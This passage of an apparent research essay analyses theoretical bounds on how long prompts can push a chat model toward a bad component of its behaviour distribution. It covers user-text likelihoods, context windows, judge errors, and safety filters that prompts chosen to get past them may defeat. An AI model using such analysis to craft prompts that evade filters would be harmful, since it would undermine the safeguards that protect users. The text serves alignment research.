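In a mixture, the weight of P₋ depends on how probable each component makes the prompt. But developers often don't train chat models to predict what users write. *Command A* (2025) and *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) both describe fine-tuning that leaves users' messages out of the loss. According to a summary on Hugging Face of the *Llama 2* paper, Meta did the same for the chat model that Wolf and colleagues tested.

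Two chat models could give identical replies to every prompt but assign different probabilities to users' messages. A researcher who calculates evidence from those messages could then get very different values of β for the two models. Fine-tuning on replies alone doesn't favour either model.

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, measured how well models predict real users' messages to ChatGPT. They report perplexity, whose logarithm is the average loss per token:

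| Model | Perplexity | Loss per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 98.3 | 4.59 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 26.2 | 3.27 |
| UserLM-8b, trained to write as a user | 5.6 | 1.72 |

The chat model loses 1.54 nats per token more than the specialist. Over a 20-token message that is 31 nats, more than Wolf and colleagues' estimate of log(1/α). The bounds use a ratio of two components' probabilities, so any error the components share would cancel out, but some of the error may not be shared.

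The best reply is that fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) stresses, and pretraining covers all kinds of text. A perplexity of 26 is also far better than random guessing, which would give more than 100,000. The base model did worse than the chat model, probably because the chat format was unfamiliar to it, so there is no sign here that chat training destroyed the model's knowledge of user text.

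Some developers also train on the user's side of the conversation. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) proposes training on both sides, and OpenAI's fine-tuning service once gave prompt tokens a default loss weight of 0.01, according to *Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2024). Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues trained 525 models with different loss weights on prompts and replies in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025). Giving prompts zero weight and replies full weight never produced the best average score, and it often left models less robust to small changes in the prompt.

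The objection is strong against putting log ratios from user text straight into Theorem 1, but much weaker against curves fitted to a model's replies, because fitting them doesn't require the probability of the user's text. A direct check is to plot the change in the behaviour's log-odds against the log ratio calculated from the prompt. If each component nearly always shows its own behaviour, an exact mixture gives a slope of about 1. A slope of 0.1 would mean the calculated prompt length is about ten times too short.

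### Windows, judges and filters

The theorems allow prompts of any length, but real models have a context window, which limits how much text they can read at once. A window of one million tokens holds about 50,000 sentences of 20 tokens. With β = 1 and η = 0.8, the 5,600 sentences needed for log(1/α) = 20 would fit, but the 83,000 needed for log(1/α) = 40 would not. Wolf and colleagues note that a limit on prompt length could in theory protect a well-aligned model.

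The guarantee covers only the next sentence. In an exact mixture, the same limit applies to the expected score of each later sentence, because the model's own text does not change the average weight of P₋. But a real model may recover after one bad sentence. For longer answers, Wolf and colleagues suggest scoring paragraphs instead of sentences, which would require new estimates of α and β.

The score also depends on the judge. Suppose a judge mislabels 5% of good replies as bad and 5% of bad replies as good. The measured rate of bad replies then stays between 5% and 95%, so the measured log-odds stay between −2.9 and +2.9. A one-in-a-million behaviour is measured as about one in twenty, and the curve levels off even if the evidence keeps growing. Testing the judge on replies with known labels shows both limits.

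Adding a filter or changing a model's activations creates a different system. Wolf and colleagues analyse models with frozen weights and leave out activation methods, although their theorem on choosing the best of several answers covers one kind of selection. A system with a filter still defines a distribution over text, so the theorem can apply to it, but only with that system's own components, α and β. Suppose P₋ writes only bad sentences, and a filter replaces 99% of them with refusals that score +1. If that rate holds after every prompt, the system's expected score never falls below 0.98, even when P₋ has all the weight. Such a guarantee needs the filter's worst miss rate over all prompts, because the filter may miss far more than its average on prompts chosen to get past it.

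### Warning signs

When P₋ writes the prompt, its KL divergence from the whole model should fall to zero and stay there. Once the weight of P₋ reaches 99%, the divergence at the next sentence can return to 1 nat only if the odds against P₋ rise from 0.01 to at least 1.72. The chance that text from P₋ ever causes this is at most 0.6%. A fall in the divergence does not prove that the weight is high, because the divergence is also low wherever both components predict the same next sentence.

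| Symptom | Possible causes | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds stop rising as the prompt grows | Later sentences carry less evidence, the model discounts old text, or the judge makes errors | A constant β will make the predicted prompt too short; check the judge before fitting a new curve |
| KL divergence falls and then returns | The components agreed for a while, early text left the context window, or the stand-in is not a true component | If the total keeps growing with length, no fixed α fits |
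| Results depend on formatting, as with the separators in Wolf and colleagues' experiments | The format itself is evidence for a component, or training covered that format poorly | The estimates of α and β hold only for the format tested |
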